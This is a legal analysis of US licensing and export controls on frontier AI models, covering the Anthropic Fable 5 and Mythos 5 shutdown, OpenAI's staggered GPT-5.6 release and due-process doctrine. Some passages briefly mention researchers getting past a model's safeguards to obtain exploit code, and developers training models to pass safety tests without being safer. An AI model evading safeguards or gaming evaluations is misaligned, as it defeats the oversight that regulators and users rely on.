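Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that, until further notice, it had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or giving any "foreign person" access, according to the text quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic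 had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic was thus an incumbent that needed a license for the first time, and it got no transition period. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, according to a person close to the company, the government had tested Fable 5 before the release and approved it. If so, the approval did not protect Anthropic, just as the city clerk's alleged promise did not protect the marijuana company in Hamtramck.

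The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, and later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. At a formal hearing, Commerce would have had to answer that evidence or risk losing. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government had described its own evidence only verbally when the statement was issued.

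Negotiations settled the matter in 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for users on an approved list. The list covered more than 100 institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the government more testing before future releases. Access returned on July 1, the day after Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

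Lutnick ended the requirement without granting a license under it, so later developers have no decision on an application to study. The Center for Data Innovation complained that the settlement produced no published standard for what had triggered the controls or what had satisfied the government. But the private meetings took 18 days, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new target for its simplest contested hearings is about five months. A developer losing customers every day might well prefer the faster process.

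### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department has long sent companies private notices, called "is informed" letters, telling them that they need a license for particular exports. It has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of the Anthropic directive as unprecedented.

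Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns diversion to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither had previously been the basis for a license requirement covering every foreigner.

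Customers of Fable 5 send questions and receive answers over the internet, while the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), treated remote access to software as outside export controls unless the user also received the technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

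Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply. Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to releasing its technology, because a foreign laboratory can copy much of the model's ability by training its own model on large numbers of answers. The essay finds this argument weak because the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can laboriously work back to the source code. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a better argument about particular answers, because export law covers "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. That would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use.

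No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Commerce could therefore use the same legal theory against another developer.

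### What export applicants get instead of the APA

The Export Control Reform Act removes nearly all the procedure that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) would otherwise provide. *50 U.S.C. § 4821(a)* exempts decisions under the export control statute from the APA's rules on formal hearings, the burden of proof and brief explanations of denials, and from its chapter on judicial review, including the "arbitrary or capricious" test. An appendix published by the National Academies described a similar exemption in an earlier export statute as depriving exporters, as a starting point, of both administrative and judicial review.

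Section 4821(a) makes an exception for civil penalties, which Commerce can impose only after a formal hearing on the record. Anthropic could therefore have claimed a trial-type hearing if it had defied Lutnick's letter and Commerce had tried to fine it, but it gave up that chance by obeying. Few companies would defy such a letter to get a hearing, since a deliberate violation is also a crime.

The export regulations give applicants a modest substitute for a hearing. Under section 750.6, BIS must notify an applicant in writing if it intends to deny the application. The notice gives the legal basis, any changes that might lead BIS to reconsider, and the specific reasons as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant then has 20 days to respond before the denial, an opportunity that the APA minimum does not provide.

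Under part 756, the applicant can appeal within 45 days to the Under Secretary who runs BIS. He may allow an informal hearing but doesn't have to, and his decision is final. The appeal would be of little use to a company in Anthropic's position, because the Under Secretary works for the Secretary who signed the letter.

These protections apply to decisions on license applications, but most of the damage to Anthropic came from the earlier decision that it needed a license. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review license applications, but Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that officials "don't necessarily" put "is informed" letters through the same process (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce can therefore block a model with fewer officials involved than it normally needs to approve one.

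### A presumption of denial

Under the regulations, BIS reviews applications for some exports with a "presumption of denial". Section 744.22, the military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited, sets this policy for the licenses it requires.

The presumption of denial is an instruction to officials about how to use their discretion, and works much like a heavy burden of persuasion on the applicant. The applicant starts from a refusal and must give BIS a good enough reason to grant the license. The regulations do not specify how good the reason must be. If officials thought a model was 60% likely to be safe to export, the applicant would win under the APA's usual standard, but officials could still refuse under a presumption of denial. An export applicant could not ask a court to correct the burden of proof under the APA, as the claimants' opponents did in *Greenwich Collieries*, because section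 556(d) does not apply.

The presumption would be especially hard for an AI developer to overcome. A company selling a machine tool can identify the buyer, the factory and the intended use. Anthropic was offering Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people and could not sort them by nationality, let alone prove that none of them worked for a foreign intelligence service. It might have done better by applying to serve only a short list of known customers, similar to the arrangement Lutnick accepted for Mythos 5 on June 26.

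That arrangement also depends heavily on the officials in charge. Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards" were in place only two weeks after he had stopped all foreign access, and he did not have to explain publicly what had persuaded him. A proposal in War on the Rocks would reverse the burden by requiring the government to justify any restriction. Congress would create a narrow emergency power over models, with written findings, time limits and judicial review.

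### Constitutional claims that survive

Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims, so courts will probably still hear them. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a dismissed CIA employee could not challenge his dismissal under the APA because the statute left the decision to the director's discretion. But the Supreme Court let his constitutional claims proceed, because Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar them.

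A due process claim would face the same difficulty as in the casino cases, because officials may refuse an export license for broad reasons of national security. A presumption of denial makes an entitlement even less likely. The Supreme Court also held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations.

An incumbent can rely on its existing property. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had bought several wind farm projects in Oregon, some near a Navy training area. President Obama ordered it to sell them on national security grounds, under a statute that barred courts from reviewing his action. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still bring a due process claim and was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Under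 *Ralls*, Anthropic could have asked to see and answer the unclassified part of the case against Fable 5. The government would have replied that Ralls lost the projects themselves, while Anthropic kept its models and American customers and lost only permission to serve foreigners. It could also have argued that the danger was urgent enough to postpone any hearing until after the shutdown. A newcomer with no product on sale could use the case much less.

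Free speech claims also survive, including the claim that the government punished a company for its opinions. Anthropic made that claim in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk and banned defense contractors from doing business with it. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing the department's views on the use of AI, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. She called the government's supporting record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). So a judge will examine the reasons for a national security measure against an AI developer. But a retaliation claim requires evidence of a bad motive, and a developer with no history of quarrels with the government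 would not have that evidence.

A company can also argue, without relying on the APA, that Commerce acted wholly outside its statutory powers. The dispute over remote access gives this argument some force, but such claims rarely succeed, and the Supreme Court compared one to a Hail Mary pass in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

The second method began with an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models" (section 3). The section gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer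 could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

The framework did not yet exist when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. In late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved users. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

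OpenAI agreed to a staggered release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, beginning with 20 partners (Quartz, 2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company described a looser process, in which it shared names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

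The Commerce Department's AI testing center examined GPT 5.6 while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who told Axios on July 7 that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad release. OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official rejected the "green light" description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing rested entirely with the companies.

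The official pointed to section 3(c) of the executive order, which provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Section 3(c) prevents agencies from using the framework as authority for a license requirement, but it does not ban licensing under other laws, and section 5(a) expressly preserves agencies' powers under those laws. Commerce could therefore demand export licenses ten days after the President had disclaimed mandatory licensing.

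### Why a clearance is hard to challenge

If OpenAI had changed its mind in the second week and asked a court to lift the restrictions, it would normally have needed a final agency action under section 704 of the APA. The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final only if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. A request meets neither condition if officials are still testing the model and the company may lawfully refuse. OpenAI had not filed an application, so there was nothing for an agency to deny and explain. A court might also doubt that a White House office that mainly advises the President is an "agency".

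Section 5(c) of the executive order states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept its model for 40 days instead of 30. A due process claim would probably fail too, because no law promised OpenAI a clearance, and a company that agrees to delay its own product has trouble showing that the government deprived it of anything.

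The developer's best answer is that it did not agree freely. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban books, and the distributors were formally free to ignore its notices, but the Supreme Court considered the notices' practical effect and held the scheme unconstitutional. A developer would need evidence of a comparable threat and would have to persuade the court that releasing a model is speech.

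The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats what happened to Anthropic as the threat. Adam Conner of the center, a progressive think tank, argues that the President has taken control, without authority from Congress, of the standards for new models, early access to them and their release dates. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner warns that officials could secretly favor one company over another, or demand changes to what a model says about politics. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review of any such restriction.

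The administration describes the executive order correctly, and OpenAI called its own cooperation voluntary. Conner is more persuasive about the pressure on the next developer. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make a company come forward, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers ignored the order's pathway, and that the industry was now aware of this.

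A developer that accepts a request to delay a model's release probably has no decision to challenge. If it refuses and releases the model, it may receive a letter like Anthropic's. That letter would be a binding decision with legal consequences, but Congress has exempted such decisions from review under the APA.

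## Disability benefits and the Mathews v. Eldridge test, applied to a first AI license

If a refused developer has a protected interest, the Due Process Clause entitles it to some procedure even if Congress has required none. Courts decide how much by weighing three factors that the Supreme Court set out in Mathews v. Eldridge, a 1976 case about disability benefits. Most of the well-known licensing cases since then concern people who already held a license, so a first-time applicant has to argue partly by analogy.

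### Benefits stopped by letter

George Eldridge began receiving Social Security disability benefits in June 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his condition. He answered that he was no better and named his doctors. After getting reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, the agency wrote to him that it had tentatively decided he was no longer disabled, gave its reasons, and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency made its decision final, and his payments ended after July.

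Eldridge could have asked the agency to reconsider and then demanded an oral hearing before an administrative law judge. If he had won, the government would have paid him everything it had withheld. But people who took that route usually waited more than a year without benefits for a decision. He sued instead, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to an oral hearing before his benefits stopped. Two lower courts agreed, relying on *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which had required such a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments.

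The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two. Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote that the procedure due in a given case generally depends on three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the extra procedure would cost

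On the private interest, Powell reasoned that Eldridge stood to lose only the use of his income during the wait, because a successful claimant received back pay. Unlike welfare, which went to people with almost nothing to live on, disability benefits did not depend on need, so a recipient might have savings or a working spouse. Powell accepted that a mistaken cutoff could still cause real hardship. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called it speculative to assume the loss would be limited. He pointed to an indication in the record that the cutoff had led to foreclosure on the Eldridge home and repossession of the furniture, leaving the parents and children to sleep in one bed.

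The majority thought the risk of error was low because the decision depended mostly on medical reports. Doctors could put their findings in writing, attach X-rays and laboratory results, and had little reason to lie. Welfare cases more often depended on whether a witness was truthful, and many welfare recipients could not write well enough to argue on paper. Some disability cases also involved a person's honesty, but Powell wrote that the procedure should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

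Groups supporting Eldridge answered that the results of the agency's own appeals showed how often it was wrong. The parties' figures for reversals ran from 3.3%, an overall rate that included people who had never appealed, to 58.6%, the rate among people who had lost at reconsideration and appealed again. Neither measured accuracy very well. Claimants could add evidence at every stage, and the agency ordered a new medical examination in roughly 30% to 40% of appealed cases, so a reversal might only mean that the file had changed. But some people who gave up may have been disabled. The Court treated the rates as relevant but not controlling. Similar statistics would be just as ambiguous for AI licenses, because a developer that wins its appeal after adding a better safety filter has not shown that the first refusal was a mistake.

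On the government's side, Powell counted the cost of more hearings and of paying ineligible people until those hearings took place. He did not estimate the cost but said it "would not be insubstantial". He added that money spent protecting undeserving claimants might eventually be taken from deserving ones, and that courts should give substantial weight to officials' good-faith judgment that their procedures were fair.

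The written procedure upheld in *Mathews* was generous, although the case is usually cited against people who want hearings. Before his benefits stopped, Eldridge received a tentative decision with reasons and a chance to answer it. Recipients could also get a summary of the evidence and see their files. The APA guarantees none of this to an applicant whose statute provides only for a decision on written submissions. A developer with a protected interest could therefore use *Mathews* to ask for more than the APA guarantees, as long as it did not insist on a trial-type hearing.

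### Licenses that people already held

The Supreme Court soon applied the three factors to licenses. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), Illinois had revoked a Chicago truck driver's license by letter and offered a hearing only afterwards, under a regulation that called for revocation after a third suspension within ten years. The Court upheld the procedure. It thought a driver's license mattered less than disability benefits, partly because Illinois could issue special permits to people who drove for a living. The risk of error was small, since officials mostly counted convictions he had already been able to contest in court. The driver disputed none of them and wanted a hearing mainly to ask for leniency. The state also had a strong interest in getting unsafe drivers off the road quickly.

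An AI agency could cite *Dixon* if it refused a license because a model did not meet a fixed limit on a named test. Applying the limit would be as mechanical as counting suspensions. But the driver in *Dixon* had been able to fight each speeding ticket before a judge, so the comparison would be much weaker if the developer had never had a chance to dispute its score.

*Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) involved facts that no court had yet tested. Massachusetts suspended a driver's license for 90 days if the driver refused a breath test after a drunk-driving arrest. Officials acted on the police officer's report, and the driver could get a hearing as soon as he handed in the license. The Court held, five to four, that this procedure was enough. The majority considered an officer's firsthand report reliable enough for a temporary suspension, even though officers would sometimes be wrong, and it again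 relied on highway safety.

On the same day, the Court found a violation in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). John Barchi trained harness racehorses in New York. The state suspended his license for 15 days after a laboratory found a stimulant in one of his horses. New York law presumed that the trainer was responsible unless he showed otherwise. The Court allowed the state to suspend him before a hearing because the laboratory result gave it good grounds and the state had an interest in honest racing. But the state had not guaranteed him a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

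In all three cases, the license holder lost the license before any hearing on the state's decision. The Court accepted this because the state had reliable evidence and a reason to act fast, and *Barry* required the later hearing to be quick. A first-time applicant's situation differs on nearly all of these points.

### When the applicant has nothing yet

The private interest is usually weaker before a license exists. Judge Henry Friendly wrote in *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975), an article Powell cited in *Mathews*, that losing what one has is different in human terms from failing to get what one wants. The Supreme Court adopted the point in *Greenholtz v. Nebraska Penal Inmates*, the parole case. It held that an informal interview and a statement of the board's reasons for refusing parole satisfied due process. The board did not have to hold a formal hearing for every prisoner or list the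 evidence it had relied on.

If an AI agency cited *Greenholtz*, a developer would reply that the parole board judged a prisoner's character and readiness for release from a whole prison record, while the agency's refusal may depend on a few tests that an expert can check.

The government's interest also changes, this time in the applicant's favor. A dangerous driver is already on the road, so holding a hearing before suspending the license leaves the public at risk. A model that has never been released stays off the market during the hearing, so public safety gives the agency little reason to deny a license before hearing from the developer. This argument does not help a developer whose model is already on sale when a license requirement takes effect, because the agency could call that an emergency, as it could with an unsafe driver.

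The first-time applicant bears the cost of the delay instead. Unlike Eldridge, who would have received back pay, a developer that eventually wins its license generally cannot recover the sales it missed. *Barry* supports a claim to a fast decision, so it matters more to an AI applicant than the rest of these cases.

### A start-up refused its first license

Suppose a start-up has built its first frontier model and sells nothing else. Suppose also that the AI statute says the agency "shall issue" a license for any model that is reasonably safe, and that a court accepts that this wording creates a protected interest. The agency refuses the license for three reasons. Its testers got past the model's safeguards in 40 of 500 attempts. It believes the chief executive left a bad internal test result out of the application. It also predicts that the model would help people with little training to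 attack water systems.

The company disputes all of this. It says the testers used a copy of the model without the final safety filter, that the chief executive never saw the missing result, and that the prediction is too pessimistic.

Congress could not defeat the claim by stating in the same statute that applicants get no chance to reply. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), which concerned a school security guard dismissed without a hearing, the Supreme Court held that the law creating a property interest does not determine what procedure must protect it. The start-up can therefore ask a court to require any of four procedures, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

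**Reasons and a written reply.** The agency would send its reasons before the refusal became final, and the start-up would answer in writing. This might take a few weeks and would probably settle the dispute about the safety filter if the reasons were specific. If the letter gave the version number of the copy tested, an engineer could spot in an afternoon that the testers had used the wrong one. The company could not learn this from a letter that said only that the safeguards were inadequate.

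The case over the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic shows how much a chance to reply can matter, and how judges can disagree about it. Judge Rita Lin found that officials had feared the company could disable its models during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it had no access to a model once the military had deployed it. In Lin's view, the company could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had asked before acting.

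With access to the agency's transcripts of all 500 attempts, the start-up could check whether the 40 successes were real, how skilled the testers were and whether the answers were dangerous.

The best recent authority is the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Judge Garcia, 2026). Hesai is a Chinese company that makes lidar, a light-based distance sensor, for self-driving cars. The Defense Department put it on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which damaged its reputation and barred it from certain government contracts. The court held that the department should first have disclosed the unclassified material it meant to rely on and let Hesai respond, at least in writing. The department argued that national security justified waiting until after the listing, but it had no "particularized" explanation of how earlier notice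 would do harm, as the court required. Hesai did not have to show that its reply would have changed the result.

Garcia reasoned from the court's earlier decisions on terrorist designations and from the *Ralls* wind farm case, without working through the three *Mathews* factors. The start-up would still benefit, since its protected interest is assumed and only the procedure is at issue. The agency would answer that the government took away Hesai's right to be considered for contracts, while the start-up never had a license.

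Five weeks later, the same court ruled against Anthropic in a separate case over the Pentagon's decision, under a different statute, to remove Claude from its supply chain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges rejected the due process claim because the department needed to act quickly and could hear from the company afterwards. The department sent Anthropic its supporting materials 15 days after the first notice and considered the company's response before declining to reverse its decision. Anthropic also told the court that it had no remote "kill switch", and the majority replied that the company still shaped Claude's behavior when it trained each new version.

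Earlier in that case, the court had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An AI agency would quote that phrase. But a start-up with one product may lose its whole business if it is refused a license, and the agency is not buying the model or using it in a war. The agency also has no need to act before the start-up replies, because the model has not been released. On timing, the start-up's case is closer to Hesai's than to Anthropic's.

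Under *Mathews*, a court must weigh the drawbacks of full access. If developers see every test question, they can train their models to pass the test without making them safer. The agency could show the start-up the transcripts and retire those questions, or let the company's experts read the transcripts under a secrecy order. It could also hold some questions back for the next round. These options would be much cheaper than a trial, but writing good new tests might take the agency months.

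The company's engineers would meet informally with the evaluators who tested the model. They could ask why the evaluators tried a certain attack, then rerun it with them to see whether the final filter stopped it. A meeting would also let a speaker adjust the argument to whatever seems to trouble the decision-maker, an advantage the *Goldberg* Court saw in oral hearings.

A meeting between experts would probably help most with the prediction about water systems. Neither side can look up the answer, and they may disagree because they assume different things about how much help a beginner needs. Experts talking for a day can often find that difference faster than lawyers exchanging briefs. The agency would need to keep notes of the meeting so that others could later check whether it licensed the model because of evidence or because of a private promise.

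An oral hearing with cross-examination would be the best way to decide whether the chief executive hid the bad result. A written denial looks much the same whether or not the executive is honest, and emails may not show who read what. *Mathews* distinguished medical evidence from disputes over truthfulness for this reason.

Cross-examination would add less on the test results once the company had the transcripts. It might help in assessing the prediction, by making the agency's expert admit how uncertain it is. But it would not establish whether the prediction is right, and a confident speaker might win the exchange with a worse argument.

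| Procedure | Technical test results | The applicant's honesty | Predictions of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and a written reply | Good for clear mistakes, if the reasons are specific | Poor | Fair |
| Access to the agency's results | Very good | Fair, if documents show who knew | Good, because the company can see what the forecast rests on |
| Informal meeting with evaluators | Very good for misunderstandings | Poor | Probably the best of the four |
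| Oral hearing with cross-examination | Good, but adds little to access | The best of the four | Fair |

A court applying *Mathews* would probably require the agency to provide specific reasons and the unclassified test results, and to consider a written reply, before the refusal became final. The court would be less likely to order a meeting, although *Greenholtz* involved an interview and a meeting would be a small burden on the agency. The start-up could probably get cross-examination only on the accusation against its chief executive. Even that is uncertain, because courts applying *Mathews* judge procedures by the usual case, and most refusals may not involve honesty. The company could answer that Powell was designing a procedure for a program with millions of beneficiaries. An agency with perhaps ten applicants a year can manage a special hearing for an applicant it accuses of lying.

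### The balance in numbers

The three factors resemble a cost-benefit calculation, and at least one court has explicitly made one. Car owners in Chicago challenged the city's system for contesting parking tickets because it did not require the officer who wrote the ticket to attend the hearing. They wanted to cross-examine the officer. In *Ada Van Harken v. City of Chicago*, Judge Posner (1997) estimated for the Seventh Circuit the costs and benefits of allowing this.

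The city issued four million tickets a year, and about 67,000 drivers contested theirs in person. If police officers attended that many hearings and each hearing took two hours, the city would lose 134,000 police hours a year, or the work of 67 full-time officers. The average fine was $55. Posner supposed that the officer's presence would cut the chance of a mistaken finding from 5% to 2.5%, so the average benefit to an innocent driver would be $1.38 ($55 × 0.025). The drivers lost, though hearing officers could still summon the police officer when a case really needed it.

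Invented figures can show how the same method would apply to the start-up's demand for an oral hearing. If the agency decides on the papers, it wrongly denies a license to 8% of the applicants its staff propose to refuse, meaning that their models were safe enough. An oral hearing cuts this to 5%. Each wrongful denial costs $200 million, and each hearing costs $3 million in lawyers, experts and staff time.

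The hearing prevents a wrongful denial in three cases out of a hundred, so it saves an average of $6 million (3% of $200 million). That is twice its cost, so on these figures the start-up should get a hearing.

Now suppose that hearings sometimes lead the agency to license a dangerous model, as might happen if a skilled lawyer made a careful evaluator look unsure. If hearings raise the rate of wrongful grants by 0.1 percentage points, or one case in a thousand, and each wrongful grant costs $10 billion, the average cost is another $10 million per hearing.

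| Invented effect of one oral hearing | Average value |
|---|---|
| Fewer wrongful denials (3% of $200 million) | +$6 million |
| Cost of the hearing | −$3 million |
| **Balance before counting wrongful grants** | **+$3 million** |
| More wrongful grants (0.1% of $10 billion) | −$10 million |
| **Balance after counting them** | **−$7 million** |

With these figures, the hearing stops being worthwhile if wrongful grants rise by more than 0.03 percentage points, or three cases in ten thousand. No agency could measure a change that small. If it held ten hearings a year, it would take about a century to hold a thousand.

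It is not even known whether hearings would increase or reduce wrongful grants. The agency's lawyers can cross-examine too, and they might expose a test result that the company had hidden. If hearings reduced wrongful grants by 0.1 points, the balance would be $13 million in the start-up's favor.

The cheaper procedures also weaken the case for a hearing, because under *Mathews* a further safeguard is credited only with the value it adds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that disclosing the test results and allowing a written reply costs $200,000 and cuts wrongful denials from 8% to 6%, which saves $4 million. A hearing would then cut them only from 6% to 5%, which would save $2 million at a cost of $3 million. It would fail the test even if it never led the agency to license a dangerous model. This is probably the agency's best argument against cross-examination in an ordinary case,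 but it works only if the agency has already disclosed its files.

### Objections to the test

Posner called his own figures "inexact, to say the least" and admitted that not every judge or scholar likes this kind of analysis. He guessed that an officer's attendance would halve the error rate. Because the fine was only $55, any plausible guess would have given the same answer, whereas the result for an AI license depends on which guesses are used.

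Wrongful denials are especially hard to count. A refused model stays off the market, so the public never learns whether it would have been safe, and a court can't check the 8% in the example. The private loss is also hard to measure. A start-up's value may depend on one investor's current opinion, and in *Mathews* the majority and the dissent disagreed about how serious it was for a disabled worker to lose his income for a year.

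The test also favors the government when it can argue that a wrongly granted license might cause a disaster. If a wrongful grant would cost $1 trillion, a hearing that raised the chance of one by three in a million would lose its $3 million advantage. An agency could use the same reasoning against a written reply, since any procedure that changes officials' minds might sometimes lead them to a worse decision. A court could guard against this by borrowing the rule in *Hesai* and requiring the agency to explain specifically how hearing from the applicant would put the public at risk.

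Judges can treat the factors as a list of things to consider, without assigning numbers to them. The Supreme Court used almost no numbers in *Mathews*. This approach avoids false precision but makes results harder to predict. Two judges could accept the same facts about the start-up, give different weight to public safety, and reach opposite conclusions without either making an identifiable mistake.

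A different criticism is that the factors measure only whether a procedure produces correct decisions cheaply. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication in Mathews v. Eldridge*, published the same year as the decision, that this leaves out dignity and other values. People want to take part in decisions about their own lives, and they may reasonably resent losing a home or a job to an official who never listened, even if the official was right. The Supreme Court gave this idea some support in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), which held that students suspended from school without hearings could recover a token sum of up to one dollar for the missing procedure even if they had deserved the suspensions.

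Defenders of *Mathews* can answer that dignity gives courts little guidance about how much procedure to require. Nearly everyone would feel better treated after a full trial, but an agency that held one for everybody would decide very few cases. The dignity objection is also weaker when the applicant is a company, because a company has no feelings. Investors in the start-up want an accurate decision soon, and the three factors cover most of what matters to them.

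The chief executive accused of hiding a test result, by contrast, may care more about answering the charge in person than about the license, and the harm to her would remain even if the agency refused to license the model for other, valid reasons. The cost-benefit table gives that harm no value.

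## New drug approval: a statute that makes the applicant prove safety

A full hearing does little for a developer that must prove its model is safe and cannot. Federal law places the same burden of proof on drug companies. Nobody may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the FDA must refuse if the company's tests leave the drug's safety in doubt. The approval is a license under the APA, and advocates of frontier AI licensing often cite the FDA as the example to follow.

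### From silence to approval

Before 1938, a company could sell a new drug without government permission, and the government could act only afterwards, by seizing mislabeled or impure drugs or prosecuting the seller. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to file an application before selling a new drug. The application took effect automatically after a fixed period unless FDA refused it after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. FDA let 9,457 applications take effect between 1938 and 1962, according to a Supreme Court opinion reproduced by FindLaw.

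Under the 1938 Act, the company already had to prove safety if FDA objected in time. FDA could refuse an application if nobody had shown the drug to be safe or if the evidence was inconclusive. But delay favored the company, because the drug went on sale if FDA's staff did not finish reading the application in time. An application typically filled about 30 volumes.

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* reversed that default and also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. FDA now has 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, to approve an application or offer a hearing on it. If FDA misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market.

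An AI bill would resemble the 1938 Act if it let a developer release a model 90 days after applying unless the agency objected. Congress could still make the developer prove safety once the agency objected. For a company whose model will be out of date in a year, the rule on agency delay could easily matter more than the burden of persuasion.

### What a drug company has to show

Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, 21 U.S.C. 355, a company must file full reports of its investigations into the drug's safety and effectiveness. Section 355(d) then lists the grounds on which FDA "shall" refuse approval. The 1962 version had six, of which three concern the evidence of safety:

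- The company's reports do not include adequate tests of safety "by all methods reasonably applicable".
- The tests show that the drug is unsafe, or "do not show" that it is safe.
- FDA has too little information to determine whether the drug is safe.

The other three grounds were inadequate manufacturing, a false or misleading label, and a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug works. If none of the six applied, FDA had to approve the drug.

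A company can therefore be denied approval even if nobody has found anything wrong with its drug. If an AI statute copied these grounds, the agency would refuse a license to a developer that had never tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, even if the agency had no evidence that the model was dangerous.

The duty to approve a drug that passes might give the applicant a property interest, as in *Foss*. But deciding whether tests "show" safety takes much more judgment than checking catch records. Drug applicants seldom need to argue that they have a property interest, because section 355 already offers them a hearing.

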